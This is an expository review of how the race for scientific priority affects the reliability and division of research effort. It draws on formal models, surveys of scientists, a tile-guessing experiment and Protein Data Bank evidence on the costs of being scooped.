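In these models, quality is an abstract quantity. Leonid Tiokhin, Minhua Yan and Thomas Morgan made it concrete in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science but reforms can help* (2021), where researchers can save time by using a smaller sample. A larger sample makes a study more likely to detect a real effect, but it takes longer to collect, and a rival may publish in the meantime.

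Their model is a computer simulation of a population of scientists who study questions using samples of different sizes. In each generation, scientists tend to imitate the strategies of those who earned most in the last one, without calculating anything themselves. The three then looked at which sample sizes had evolved in the long run, as one of them explains in Springer Nature Communities' *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* Large rewards for priority led to smaller samples, and fiercer competition made them smaller still.

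Smaldino and McElreath (2016) showed in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* that careless methods can spread even without a race, merely because labs that use them publish more and train more students.

Tiokhin and his co-authors also modeled *scoop protection*, a journal policy of treating a paper as new for a set period after a rival's paper appears. It helped because scientists who would still get credit for coming second could collect more data. But according to ASU News' *How evolution can change science for the better* (2021), some scientists carried on with a question after several others had published on it, so the community as a whole got through fewer questions.

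A reviewer for one journal thought that the main results were "a bit inevitable given the assumptions of the model". That criticism is fair for the effect of priority on sample size. If bigger samples take longer and the slower team loses, samples will shrink, which is clear without a simulation. The downside of scoop protection is less obvious and involves how scientists divide themselves among questions.

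### Spreading researchers over projects

The best-known philosophical defence of the priority rule concerns this division of labour. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a community of chemists who all want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives an individual chemist the better chance. If every chemist therefore chooses it, nobody will build models, and the community will have no answer if crystallography fails.

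Kitcher supposed that n workers on a method will solve the problem with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the chance that the method would succeed if any number of people worked on it, and k measures how quickly extra workers help. He assumed for simplicity that at most one of the methods can succeed. If there are N chemists in all, and p₁ and p₂ are the prospects of the better and the worse method, the best number to put on the better one is

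n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Some people should use the worse method whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. This holds if the community is large, if extra workers help quickly, or if p₁ and p₂ are fairly close.

With ten chemists, k = 0.2, and prospects of 0.6 for crystallography and 0.3 for model-building, the formula gives 6.7, so seven chemists should use crystallography and three should build models. They then have a 59 percent chance of finding the structure, compared with 52 percent if all ten use crystallography.

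Chemists who each pick the method most likely to work will not divide themselves this way, but wanting credit may bring them part of the way there. Suppose that all the credit goes to whoever finds the structure, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be that person. A chemist who joins nine crystallographers has a 5.2 percent chance of winning, while one who builds models alone has a 5.4 percent chance. One of the ten crystallographers therefore switches to model-building. A second would have a better chance by staying, so the community ends up with nine crystallographers and one model-builder. Its probability of success is now about 56 percent, which makes up roughly half of the shortfall.

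Kitcher asked whether people with "baser motives" might do more for their community's knowledge than high-minded ones, and in this case they do. One worry is that people who care more about glory than truth will also cheat. A LessWrong post, *research motivations and the division of cognitive labor*, says Kitcher offers little on this beyond suggesting that even fraud may play a constructive role. It replies on his behalf that fraud can ruin a career, though this would deter a rational glory-seeker only if other scientists were likely to detect the fraud.

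A diversity of methods isn't always worth having. Kitcher also considered methods that achieve little until a critical mass of people is working on them. If reaching that point takes the entire workforce, everyone should work on the better method, and a chemist who pursues another one alone in search of credit is wasting effort.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, went further and used the allocation of effort to explain why science has a priority rule. A second team that repeats a discovery adds little for society, so a rule that rewards only the first discoverer ties reward to what society gains. Scientists weigh a research programme's chance of success against the credit they could expect from joining it. The most promising programme attracts the most people, but it becomes less attractive as it fills up, and some go elsewhere. A rule that rewarded talent or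 effort might seem fairer, but it would not give scientists this reason to move to less crowded programmes.

Strevens assumes that credit goes to whoever was first. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, object that no central body assigns credit, and that individual scientists credit the person they happen to have heard of. For example, the economist Thomas Schelling is famous for a checkerboard model of how neighbourhoods become segregated, but James Sakoda had published a more general model in the previous issue of the same journal, based on a dissertation he had written twenty years before. Schelling later wrote a widely read book, and the checkerboard model is known as the Schelling model.

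In Rubin and Schneider's model, scientists who are well placed in the social network get more of the credit, even if nobody is biased and everyone is equally able. This can also make the division of labour less than optimal, because poorly connected scientists who expect somebody else to get the credit have less reason to join a research programme, however much they could contribute.

### Too many people in the same race

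Even if credit always went to the right person, nine of the ten chemists would still choose crystallography and one would choose model-building, when a split of seven and three would be better. The ninth crystallographer has a 5.6 percent chance of getting the credit but raises the chance that crystallography succeeds by only 2.2 percentage points. The difference comes from the other eight, whose chances each fall slightly. As a second model-builder, the same chemist would have added 4.5 points. Scientists choose a method by their own expected share of the credit, which is an average over everyone using it, but the community gains only what each additional person contributes.

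Economists knew this problem from studying patent races between firms. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), Glenn Loury showed that too many firms enter such a race because each ignores how it reduces the others' chances. Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin argued in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) that competitors also choose research projects that are too similar. In *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021), Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani found that, across a range of problems, competition puts too many researchers on the most valuable ones. These papers are about firms and profits, but the reasoning carries over to credit. It means that scientists racing for priority spread out too little, with too many working on the most attractive problems. This is compatible with Kitcher and Strevens, who needed only to show that the priority rule spreads researchers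 better than having everyone follow the same judgement.

In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist's incentive to enter a race also exceeds the benefit to society if the winner takes all the credit and that credit matches the result's value to society. Suppose a rival starts successfully with probability g. Another scientist who also starts successfully helps society only if the rival fails, which has probability 1 − g. But that scientist would also win half the races in which the rival is present, so their chance of getting the credit is 1 − g/2. With g at 0.9, society gains from the scientist's entry in 10 percent of cases, and the scientist gets the credit in 55 percent.

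Giving the runner-up more credit does not solve this problem. In the worked case above, a scientist who has started can expect a reward of 0.27 of the project's potential when the winner takes all, 0.32 when credit splits 71 to 29, and 0.35 when it splits 56 to 44. The expected reward rises because a less intense race produces better work, and the two scientists share the credit for it. More scientists will then want to take part. Scoop protection had a similar effect in the simulation by Tiokhin and his co-authors, where it kept people working on questions that others had already answered. Reforms that reduce rushing may therefore increase duplication.

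Kitcher and Strevens treat the quality of each person's work as fixed, so an additional researcher can only raise the chance of success. If rivals also make each other hurry, an additional researcher may do harm. Suppose a project is easy to start, and a single team has a 90 percent chance of starting it. Adding an equally able rival raises the chance that at least one team starts it to 99 percent. But if the winner gets all the credit, the discounted quality of the result falls from 0.72 to 0.48, and its expected value, before subtracting what the teams invested, falls from 0.64 to 0.48. If credit is split 56 to 44, the expected value rises to 0.69 instead. A rival also helps when the project is hard to start. If each team has only a 50 percent chance of starting it, adding the rival raises the expected value from 0.36 to 0.46 even when the winner gets all the credit.

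Merton wondered how many attempts at a discovery were worthwhile. In this model, the answer depends on how likely a lone team is to fail and how unequally the teams divide the credit. The model omits the value of a second team confirming the first team's result, so it somewhat understates the case for having two teams.

### The first positive result

In the models described so far, racing harms research by changing what scientists do. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), by the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, describes a problem that arises even if every team works as carefully as it would alone. The problem applies to research that tests whether an effect exists, where a team can get a positive or a negative result.

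Suppose that 100 of 500 hypotheses are true, so the prior odds are 0.25. A test has an 80 percent chance of giving a positive result if the hypothesis is true (the test's *power*) and a 5 percent chance if it is false. If only one team tests each hypothesis, the teams get 80 true positives and 20 false ones, so 80 percent of the claimed findings are true.

Now let five teams test every hypothesis independently, and suppose that readers hear of a finding as soon as any of the five gets a positive result. Practically all of the 100 true hypotheses will produce at least one. But each false hypothesis has had five chances to succeed by luck, and about 90 of the 400 will do so. The proportion of claimed findings that are true falls to 52 percent. With ten teams it is 38 percent. Ioannidis's general formula for n teams is

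R(1 − β^n) / [R + 1 − (1 − α)^n − Rβ^n]

where R is the prior odds, α is the chance of a false positive, and β is the chance of missing a real effect.

The damage comes from unpublished negative results, which make later positive results less likely to be true. A positive result from the first team to finish has an 80 percent chance of being true, the same as if that team had worked alone. If the first team finds nothing and doesn't publish, a positive result from the second team has only a 46 percent chance of being true. After two unpublished failures, a positive result from the third team has a 15 percent chance. Readers who don't know about the failures will trust all these findings equally.

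Negative results go unpublished partly because the priority rule gives credit to the first person to discover something, and finding nothing seldom counts as a discovery. However, Ioannidis noted that a negative result becomes attractive once somebody else has published a positive one, since refuting a prominent claim can also earn credit. Crowded fields may therefore correct their errors faster than less crowded ones, even if they also make more of them.

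If readers could see the results of all five teams, having more teams would be an advantage. A true hypothesis will usually get four or five positive results, and a false one none or one. Among the 500 hypotheses, about 94 true ones will have at least three positive results out of five, as will, on average, fewer than one of the false ones. A reader who believed only those findings would be right more than 99 percent of the time. About 81 false hypotheses and fewer than one true one will have exactly one positive result. The advantage comes from readers seeing the negative results, since the teams' experiments are the same either way. It also requires the teams' errors to be independent, because five teams that analyse the same flawed dataset provide little more evidence than one.

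In the simulation by Tiokhin and his co-authors, the natural remedy of rewarding scientists for publishing negative results backfired. According to Springer Nature Communities, a publication in the simulation earned the same reward whatever the size of the study. Once negative results were well rewarded, the best strategy was to run many small studies, which mostly produce negative results whether or not an effect exists. ASU News reports that scoop protection did not remove this incentive when new studies were easy to set up.

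Requiring more preparation before each study helped, for example by making labs register the plan of every study in advance. Suppose a study takes one day per subject. A lab that uses 20 subjects per study can finish five studies in the time another lab finishes one with 100. If every study also needs 100 days of preparation, the small studies take 120 days each and the large one takes 200, so the lab with smaller samples publishes less than twice as many studies.

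## Surveys, interviews and experiments with scientists

The models of racing assume that scientists worry about rivals and cut their work short because of them. Sociologists have asked scientists about this worry since the 1960s, and most respondents felt it at least slightly. Its effect on their work is harder to learn by asking, because a scientist who hurried to beat a rival can't know how the project would have turned out without one. Two pairs of researchers have therefore run experiments in which they decided who faced a rival.

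### How many scientists worry, and how many keep quiet

For *Competition in Science* (1974), Hagstrom used a questionnaire he had sent in 1966 to a random sample of mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists at American universities. He received 1,947 replies, a response rate of 89 percent. More than 60 percent of respondents said another scientist had beaten them to publishing a discovery at least once in their careers. About a third were moderately or very worried that it would happen to their current work. Scientists who published a lot and were often cited were more likely to have been scooped, and young scientists were more likely to worry about it.

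These figures are compatible with the low rate of multiples in ordinary research, around 3 percent, because scientists work on many projects over a career. Someone with a 3 percent chance of being scooped on each project has a 60 percent chance of being scooped at least once in thirty projects. Some scientists probably also counted rival papers that took away only part of what was new in their own.

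*For Money or Glory?* (Hong and Walsh, 2008) compared the answers Hagstrom collected with those of 202 biologists, mathematicians and physicists who answered much the same questions in 1998. The table shows the percentage in each field who were at least slightly worried about being scooped, and the percentage who did not feel safe discussing their current research with everyone doing similar work.

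| Field | Worried, 1966 | Worried, 1998 | Guarded, 1966 | Guarded, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental biology | 63 | 81 | 55 | 87 |
| Mathematics | 60 | 68 | 45 | 55 |
| Physics | 68 | 67 | 48 | 64 |

Worry about rivals rose sharply only in biology, but scientists became more guarded in all three fields. Physicists became more guarded without becoming more worried, so fear of being scooped can't fully explain the change. The two surveys are also not perfectly comparable, because Hagstrom sampled universities with graduate programmes, while the later survey sampled the membership lists of professional societies and got replies from only about half. The 1998 figures come from about forty mathematicians and about sixty physicists in those two fields.

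In the 1998 survey, scientists who worried more about rivals were also more secretive. Each step up a four-point scale of worry was associated with 2.2 times the odds of a more secretive answer, and the association was much stronger among biologists than among other scientists. Hong and Walsh also found mixed evidence on whether commerce was making universities secretive. Scientists with industry funding were more secretive, although this result weakened when Hong and Walsh filled in missing answers. Scientists with collaborators in industry were, if anything, more open, and holding a patent application made no clear difference overall.

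The survey questioned each person only once, so it can't show whether worry causes secrecy. Cautious people may be prone to both. An experiment in *The Effects of Competition and Scarcity on Interpersonal Communication in Organizations* supports a causal link, though not specifically among scientists. The experimenters paid people for their performance on a task and let them exchange information. In half of the groups, they added a small bonus for doing better than the others. Participants stood to gain more from sharing freely than from winning the bonus, but those who could win it shared less.

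Secrecy affects the reliability of research even when the secretive team has worked carefully, because other scientists need data and methods to check a result. Hong and Walsh cite a 2002 survey by Campbell and colleagues in which 28 percent of respondents said that secretive behaviour had prevented them from verifying published research, and 21 percent said it had made them abandon a promising line of work. The models of when to stop and publish do not include this effect of racing.

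During the race for superconductors in the late 1980s, the physicist Paul Chu submitted two papers that wrote ytterbium instead of yttrium in a key formula. The formula leaked while the papers were under review, and Chu corrected it before returning the final proofs. Some of those who had followed the leaked version accused him of planting the error. Chu said it was an honest mistake, and others in the field said they would have understood a deliberate one, given how much was at stake.

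### Scientists' own accounts of competition

Questionnaires like these don't show how competition affects scientists' daily decisions. For *The Perverse Effects of Competition on Scientists' Work and Relationships* (2007), Anderson, Ronning and colleagues held six group discussions in 2002 with 51 early- and mid-career scientists at major American research universities, most of them in biomedical or behavioural fields. The researchers asked about work, ethical rules, success and careers. They did not ask about competition, but the scientists kept bringing it up.

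One participant described almost exactly the decision in Hill and Stein's model. After an experiment with one set of controls, the scientist could run a second series to back up the result, but that would take three more months and delay publication by at least six. By then, the scientist said, "some bigger lab's going to come along and publish your stuff", so the second series tended not to get much time. Another participant described laboratories that make a quick, striking observation and move on to the next fashionable topic without working out the details.

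Others talked about obstructing rivals. Some left small but necessary details out of their methods so that nobody could catch up by repeating the experiment. One laboratory head told his group to have a manuscript nearly finished before presenting anything at a conference, because a large laboratory could put five or six researchers on the same idea and publish first. A mid-career scientist admitted placing things in his papers to tempt competitors into embarrassing mistakes. In another story, a senior scientist received a rival's paper to review and delayed it because it would have beaten his own laboratory. Two of his juniors quietly slowed their own work, and the rival got the credit.

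None of the 51 scientists interviewed by Anderson and colleagues mentioned a benefit of competition. Three decades earlier, Hagstrom was far more favourable, arguing that independent multiple discovery helps to ensure that new results enter the body of accepted knowledge, and that beside such benefits "the dysfunctions seem clearly less important". Science may have become harsher since then, as many of the participants believed. But the method also matters, because people talking about ethics and careers will more readily remember rivals who wronged them than rivals who made them work harder. Anderson and colleagues accept that they would have heard about benefits if they had asked.

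In these discussions, "competition" also covers more than priority races. The scientists were competing for grants, jobs and promotion, often with people who worked on entirely different questions. One participant obtained a result three times in one week and could not reproduce it the next, but published it anyway because her department chair had told her she needed more papers that year. No rival was about to scoop her, and she would have needed the paper even if journals gave no weight to who came first.

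Astronomers describe a similar pressure in *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (Heuritsch, 2018), which draws on interviews with nine people at Leiden University, from master's students to faculty. They were curious about the universe and valued research for its truth, but felt that funders and employers judged them by their output. Heuritsch concluded that this pressure led to premature publication and to papers that were hard to read or replicate. Researchers may publish prematurely because they fear a rival or because they fear a hiring committee, and the paper looks the same in either case, so complaints about rushed work can't all count as evidence against the priority rule.

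Heuritsch later tried to measure the effect of this pressure with a worldwide survey of astronomers, which drew 3,509 replies. *Reflexive Behaviour* (Heuritsch, 2021) found that differences in perceived publication pressure accounted for 10 percent of the variation in how much misconduct the astronomers reported. Misconduct included minor offences, such as splitting one study into several papers, as well as fraud. Even this modest 10 percent may partly reflect astronomers who are unhappy with their field and report more of everything bad about it. The same problem affects an earlier finding, cited by Anderson and colleagues, that scientists who see their departments as competitive are more likely to have observed misconduct by colleagues.

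These interviews and surveys are good evidence that scientists sometimes skip controls and hide methods because of rivals, since people have little reason to invent such stories about themselves. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Fifty-one volunteers cannot represent American science, and interviewees may repeat memorable stories that have passed through many laboratories. Scientists may also blame competition for shortcuts they might have taken anyway.

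### A race to guess colours

An experimenter can avoid these problems by giving some people a rival and comparing them with people who have none. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) had people play a computer game in which they chose between publishing now and collecting more data. A journal accepted the study plan before they ran the experiment, so they could not choose their hypotheses to fit the results.

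Each player saw a grid of 25 black tiles, each hiding either yellow or blue, and had to guess which colour was more common. Clicking on a tile revealed its colour, but players could click only once a second. They could guess whenever they liked and then moved on to a new grid. A right guess earned 15 cents and a wrong one lost 15 cents.

The tiles stand for data. Suppose a player has turned over seven tiles and found six yellow and one blue. If every arrangement of the remaining tiles is equally likely, there is an 88 percent chance that yellow is the majority colour. Turning over more tiles would make the player more certain but take more time.

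Players without competition had 20 minutes to earn as much as they could. Players in the competitive version faced the recorded guesses of an earlier player of the same sex who had played without competition. If the earlier player had guessed correctly in less time, the new player got nothing for that grid, whether right or wrong. If the earlier player had guessed wrong, the new player could still win or lose the usual amount.

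The payoffs show why haste is tempting. In points, where a right guess earns one and a wrong guess loses one, a player who guesses first and is right with probability p can expect

2p − 1

A player who guesses second, after a rival who is right with probability q, can expect

(1 − q)(2p − 1)

The second formula treats the two guesses as independent. If the rival is right 80 percent of the time, guessing second with 85 percent accuracy is worth 0.14 points. Guessing first with 75 percent accuracy is worth 0.50 points, so the player should guess first despite the lower accuracy.

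A player facing a careless rival does better by waiting. If the rival guesses almost at once and is right 60 percent of the time, a player who tries to be faster can hardly be more accurate than that, and so can expect about 0.20 points. A player who waits until 95 percent sure can expect 0.36. But this advantage depends on the computer detecting the rival's mistake immediately and giving no credit for it. A journal usually has no such way to tell whether a hasty paper it publishes is wrong, so a careful scientist who comes second has less protection than a careful player.

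Tiokhin and Derex analysed the play of 260 students at Arizona State University. Players with a rival turned over 3.7 fewer tiles per grid (uncertainty range about 2.4 to 5) and were 7 percentage points less likely to guess correctly (range about 3 to 11), so both effects are clearly more than noise. Assignment was not strictly random, because players joined the competitive version when an earlier player was available to face. This is unlikely to explain the difference, since the students did not choose which version to play.

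Half of the students had to solve an arithmetic problem before each click, so they could also beat a rival by doing the sums faster, without losing accuracy. Economists have often found that competition makes people work harder at tasks like this, but players with a rival did not solve the problems measurably faster. They turned over 3.1 fewer tiles and were again 7 points less accurate. By the standard that Tiokhin and Derex had set in advance, the result on speed was inconclusive, although a further analysis favoured no effect. They suggest that guessing earlier takes less effort than calculating faster, so people who can do either will guess earlier. If they are right, competition should make people work harder mainly on tasks where they cannot get ahead by being less careful.

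In an earlier experiment, people also collected far less information when a competitor could act first. *Rivals in the dark* (Phillips, Hertwig and colleagues, 2014) had them choose between uncertain options that the competitor could take while they were still examining them. In the accompanying simulations, choosing quickly was the best policy for someone who expected a fast competitor or, like most scientists, did not know how fast the competitor would be.

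The tile game left out much of what might keep a scientist careful. Players could not move to a question that nobody else was working on, and one wrong answer did not make the next question harder, whereas a researcher who builds on a mistake may waste years. But players were also penalized for mistakes more reliably than scientists are, since every wrong guess that counted lost them as much as a right one earned. Tiokhin and Derex point out that in psychology, nobody ever tries to replicate most published studies, and those that fail replication are still cited. The size of the effect in the game is therefore no guide to its size in a laboratory.

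The game also doesn't show whether the group as a whole would be worse off with competition. Players with a rival made more mistakes, but they finished each grid sooner, and Tiokhin and Derex found no sign that they earned less per minute. The rivals were also recordings of people who had been in no hurry. In a real race, the sides can respond to each other, and each may rush because it expects the other to.

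### Asking scientists to imagine a rival

Hill and Stein put the choice to working scientists in an anonymous survey. They wrote to just over 3,000 structural biologists who had been active in the PDB and received 309 complete replies. Each respondent answered two questions about imaginary projects and was randomly assigned one of two versions of each question.

In the first question, the scientist had some preliminary results and expected to publish them in either a high-impact journal, such as *Science* or *Nature*, or a medium-impact journal in the field. Respondents estimated the chance that another team was working on a very similar project, and their average answer was 57 percent for the medium-impact project and 72 percent for the high-impact one. This agrees with the model's prediction that projects with higher potential attract more rivals, or at least suggests that scientists expect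 them to.

Both answers are surprisingly high, given that fewer than one protein structure in ten ends up in a recorded race. The comparison is a little unfair, because a rival may give up without leaving a record, and "very similar" is a looser description than "the same". Still, scientists who believe they have a rival on more than half of their ordinary projects are probably imagining some of them. Structural biologists also overestimate how much credit the loser of a race gives up, so the two mistaken beliefs may make them hurry more than they need to.

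The second question described a project for which the scientist had some preliminary results. It put the chance that somebody else was doing something very similar at either less than 10 percent or more than 90 percent. Scientists told that a rival was unlikely said they would need 17 months on average to finish and submit the paper, compared with 11 months for those told that a rival was likely.

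The scientists then said whether they would take each of six steps before submitting: replicate the key experiments, run additional supporting experiments, review the code, review the analysis, proofread the manuscript and review the literature. Hill and Stein gave one point for each "yes", half a point for "maybe" and none for "no", and averaged these into an index. The index was 3.4 percent lower for scientists with a rival. The drop was between 5 and 10 percent for replication and extra experiments, which matter more than proofreading for getting the result right.

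To see whether structural biology was a special case, Hill and Stein extended the survey to nine other fields, from immunology and ecology to optics and social psychology. They contacted nearly 100,000 researchers and received 8,237 complete replies, including some from structural biologists. Scientists who imagined a rival planned to finish sooner in every field and planned fewer checks in nearly every field. The index was lower with an imagined rival in ten of the eleven groups, which included two overlapping samples of structural biologists, and the difference was statistically significant in nine groups.

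Structural biology did stand out on the first question, where a project's importance raised the expected chance of a rival much more than it did in other fields. Hill and Stein's plausible explanation is that structural biologists have something like a map of unsolved proteins and broadly agree on which ones matter, so everyone can see which targets are important. In fields where people disagree about what is promising, or where the best work opens up a new line of inquiry, an important project need not attract many rivals. Scientists in those fields would still hurry if they knew of a rival, but their most important work would be less likely to suffer from rushing.

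### Six months less, but nearly as many checks

The structural biologists cut their planned time by about a third but their planned checks by only 3.4 percent. In the worked example of Hill and Stein's model, where quality follows 1 − e^(−m), going from 17 months to 11 would lower quality by about a fifth, a much larger fall than the one in checks. The index of checks is an average over six items, so a scientist who drops one item completely lowers their own score by about 0.17. A fall of 3.4 percent is at most 0.034, the equivalent of one scientist in five dropping a single check and the others changing nothing.

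One explanation is that scientists can save time in ways that do little harm. A team that learns of a rival can put other projects aside or stop letting a draft sit unread for a month. The 17 months probably included a lot of waiting. If most of the six months saved was waiting time, then racing gets results to other scientists earlier with little loss of quality, as defenders of the priority rule would hope.

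But the checklist may have missed most of the damage. It records whether a scientist would do a thorough review of the analysis, but not how thorough the review would be. A crystallographer who has 11 months instead of 17 might still tick every box but spend less time growing better crystals or refining the structure, and refinement was not on the list. Careful scientists may also have answered "yes" to nearly everything in both versions, so the index could differ only slightly between them. The larger falls for replication and extra experiments, which plainly take the most time, support this reading.

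Embarrassment could also hide part of the effect. Even in an anonymous survey, saying that one would submit a paper without replicating its key experiment sounds negligent, while planning to finish in 11 months just sounds efficient. If everyone exaggerated their checks by the same amount, the exaggeration would cancel out when Hill and Stein compared the two groups, but not if scientists with an imaginary rival had more to hide. The tile game avoids this problem because a player's haste is visible in the number of tiles. But only the half of the players who did arithmetic had a harmless way to hurry.

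Only about one in ten of the structural biologists replied, and about one in twelve scientists across all fields. This matters less for the comparison than it would for an ordinary poll, because people did not choose which version of the question they received, so the two groups should have been alike except in whether their version mentioned a rival. But the scientists who replied may differ from those who did not. Scientists who have lost a race, or who think about rivals a great deal, have more reason to answer such a survey and may also react more strongly to an imaginary competitor. The answers pointed in nearly the same direction across fields, but that does not remove this doubt, since the same kind of person may have replied in all of them.

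The second question also contrasts two extremes, since scientists seldom know that a rival is almost certainly present or almost certainly absent. Its two versions were at least 80 percentage points apart in the chance of a rival, while moving from a medium-impact project to a high-impact one raised the expected chance by only 15 points. If planned time falls steadily as the chance of a rival rises, those 15 points would shorten a project by only about a month and lower the index of checks by less than 1 percent. A project's importance therefore affects how carefully scientists say they would work much less than the headline figures of 17 and 11 months suggest.

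Actual behaviour might differ from these plans in either direction. People are often too optimistic about deadlines, and competition does not make crystals grow faster, so scientists might save less than the six months they predicted. The survey may also have understated the cut, because the slider for time stopped at 24 months and respondents who would have taken three years without competition could not say so. Scientists may also feel confident when answering a survey that they would replicate an experiment, but skip it if they hear that a competitor has already submitted. Hill and Stein treat the survey as support for their main evidence, the recorded quality of finished protein structures, which does not depend on self-reports.

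## What being scooped costs: evidence from protein structures

Publication records are a poor guide to what scientists lose when a rival publishes first, because they leave out teams that give up and do not show which papers report the same discovery. Projects in structural biology are easier to compare, because each team is usually trying to find the shape of a known protein, and 91 percent of structures come from the same technique, X-ray crystallography. Journals also require each team to deposit its result in the Protein Data Bank before publication.

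### How the Protein Data Bank records a race

Crystallographers grow a protein into crystals, take them to a powerful X-ray source and work out the protein's shape from the way the crystals scatter the beam. The PDB records the day of the X-ray experiment as the *collection date*. The crystallographers upload the finished structure a year or two later, at about the time they submit their paper, and that day is the *deposit date*. The structure stays secret until the *release date*, usually two to six months later, when the paper appears. If no paper has appeared after a year, the PDB releases the structure anyway.

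Crystallographers had to be pushed into this arrangement. A structure takes a long time to solve and competitors can easily exploit it, and the PDB once resorted to prize drawings to attract deposits. Most journals began to require deposits in the early 1990s. In 1998, *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS* adopted a policy of releasing each structure together with its paper. Most scientists still wait as long as the rules allow. According to RCSB PDB's *Releasing Structures on Hold for Publication*, scientists requested a hold until publication for 83.7 percent of the structures they deposited in 2013.

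The secrecy was incomplete. Under rules published during the study period by wwPDB (2015), the partnership that runs the archive, even journal reviewers could not obtain an unreleased structure from the PDB. But the website listed every unreleased deposit with its authors' names and, unless they objected, its title. A team that checked the list could learn that a rival had finished, and might then have hurried, but it could not copy the rival's structure.

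Hill and Stein used these dates to reconstruct races. They first grouped proteins whose chains of amino acids were at least 50 percent similar. The first structure that the PDB released in each group was the winner. They counted another team as having lost the race if it shared no authors with the winner and had deposited its own structure before the winner's release. Because the loser deposited before that release, it had finished without seeing the winner's structure, and would probably have been first if the winner had not existed.

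One of their examples is a race to determine the structure of an enzyme complex called Pdx-P450cam. A team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden. The PDB released Irvine's structure in June and Leiden's in August. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years. Leiden's appeared in the less prominent *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39. The Leiden team learned of Irvine's paper while its own was under review, and added that Irvine's result was "essentially identical with ours".

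Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or just under 5 percent. Most races were between two teams. Hill and Stein left out races in which the two releases came less than two weeks apart, because it was unclear who had won.

### Why the order of finish is close to luck

Comparing the citations of winners and losers would exaggerate the effect of being scooped if the best laboratories usually won, because their papers would get more citations anyway. But chance seems to decide many of these races. Experiments fail, people leave at bad moments, and once a team has submitted its paper, the publication date depends largely on editors and reviewers.

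The records mostly support this. Top-50 universities produced 28 percent of the winning projects and 22 percent of the losing ones, and Asian teams lost somewhat more often than they won. These differences are too large to be chance, but they predict only a small gap in citations. When Hill and Stein estimated how many citations each team could expect from its past record, location and university, the winners' average was only 6 percent higher. Adjusting for such differences lowered the estimated citation loss from about 25 percent to 21 percent. The structures were also about equally good on two standard measures, so worse crystallography does not explain the losers' lower citations. Both teams may have rushed, which comparing them would not reveal.

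The order in which the PDB releases structures does not always match the order of publication. Hill and Stein (2024), in *Online Appendix for Scooped!*, checked 99 races for which they had both papers' publication dates and found that the two orders agreed in 83 percent of them. Mixing up some winners and losers makes the gap between them look smaller. If publication order decided the winner and 17 percent of all races were misclassified, the true citation loss would be around 30 percent, about one and a half times the estimate. But structural biologists also watch the PDB's weekly releases, so the release date is a reasonable marker of who was first.

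### What the losing paper loses

Hill and Stein compared each loser with the winner of the same race, which removes differences in how important the proteins were.

| Outcome | Winners | Effect of being scooped |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 88% | 2.6 percentage points lower |
| In a top-ten journal | 32% | 6.2 points lower, or nearly 20% |
| Citations in five years | 28.8 | 21% fewer |
| Among the most cited tenth of papers that year | 15% | 3.6 points lower, or 24% |

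The loser's share of the pair's citations follows from the 21 percent, or more exactly 20.8:

(1 − 0.208) / [1 + (1 − 0.208)] = 0.44

Given statistical uncertainty, the citation loss could be between about 12 and 30 percent, which would give the loser between 47 and 41 percent of the total. Either way, the winner gets far less than all the citations. Hill and Stein also found a loss of 25 percent for proteins with identical chains, though with a wider margin of error, so the result is not an artefact of grouping proteins that are only 50 percent similar.

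The small effect on publication deserves more caution. These teams had already finished their structures and were usually writing or submitting a paper, so publishing took little extra work. Some losers may also be missing from the data. The wwPDB's 2015 rules let a team withdraw a deposit at any time before its paper appeared. If a scooped team did so, its structure would have no release date and the team would not be counted as a loser. The true proportion of scooped teams that never publish is therefore probably somewhat higher than the 15 percent in the data.

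Most of the citation loss comes from which journal publishes the paper. In races where both papers appeared in ranked journals, the loser received 16 percent fewer citations. When Hill and Stein compared papers in the same journal, the gap fell to 4 percent. Readers apparently care much less than editors and reviewers about who was first. But a scooped paper that still gets into a leading journal may be unusually good, which would hide some of the readers' preference for the winner.

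Teams scooped before they submit to journals such as *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell* seem to have almost no chance of publishing there. Journals do not publish lists of the papers they reject, so the evidence comes from the dates of those they accept. Of the scooped papers that appeared in these journals, 90 percent were already under review when the rival's structure came out, and the journals had already accepted about 60 percent. Less prestigious journals accept scooped papers more readily, though one publisher would share its dates only anonymously because it did not want public evidence that it published them.

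The loss also grows with the delay. Hill and Stein found no difference in citations when the two releases came about a month apart, but a loss of about 50 percent when they were eight months apart. Some of the larger loss may reflect trouble with the projects that took longest. The pattern also fits a 1994 argument by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David that a team publishing second cannot prove it would have succeeded without the first team's paper, and that its claim becomes harder to believe as time passes.

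### What the scientists lose

Hill and Stein also followed the members of winning and losing teams for five years, counting only their other work. They classed scientists who had first published no more than seven years before the race as novices, and everyone else as veterans.

| In the next five years | Novices | Veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Winners who published any biomedical paper | 47% | 99% |
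| Difference for scooped scientists | −5.8 points | −0.6 points |
| Winners who published another PDB structure | 36% | 84% |
| Difference for scooped scientists | −4.0 points | −4.0 points |
| Difference in citations to later work | −34% | −16% |

Scooped novices were about 12 percent less likely than novices on winning teams to publish again in biomedicine. Almost all veterans kept publishing, but some moved away from protein structures. Scooped and winning scientists showed no clear difference in how many papers they went on to write.

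These are surprisingly large effects for losing about six citations on a single paper. Many of the citations are probably missing because some scientists left research, and someone who stops publishing has no later papers to cite. Hill and Stein measured citations on a scale similar to a logarithm, which gives heavy weight to a fall from some citations to none, so these departures could account for most of the novices' 34 percent loss. The veterans' loss needs another explanation, perhaps that a paper in a leading journal helps its authors win grants and draws attention to their later work.

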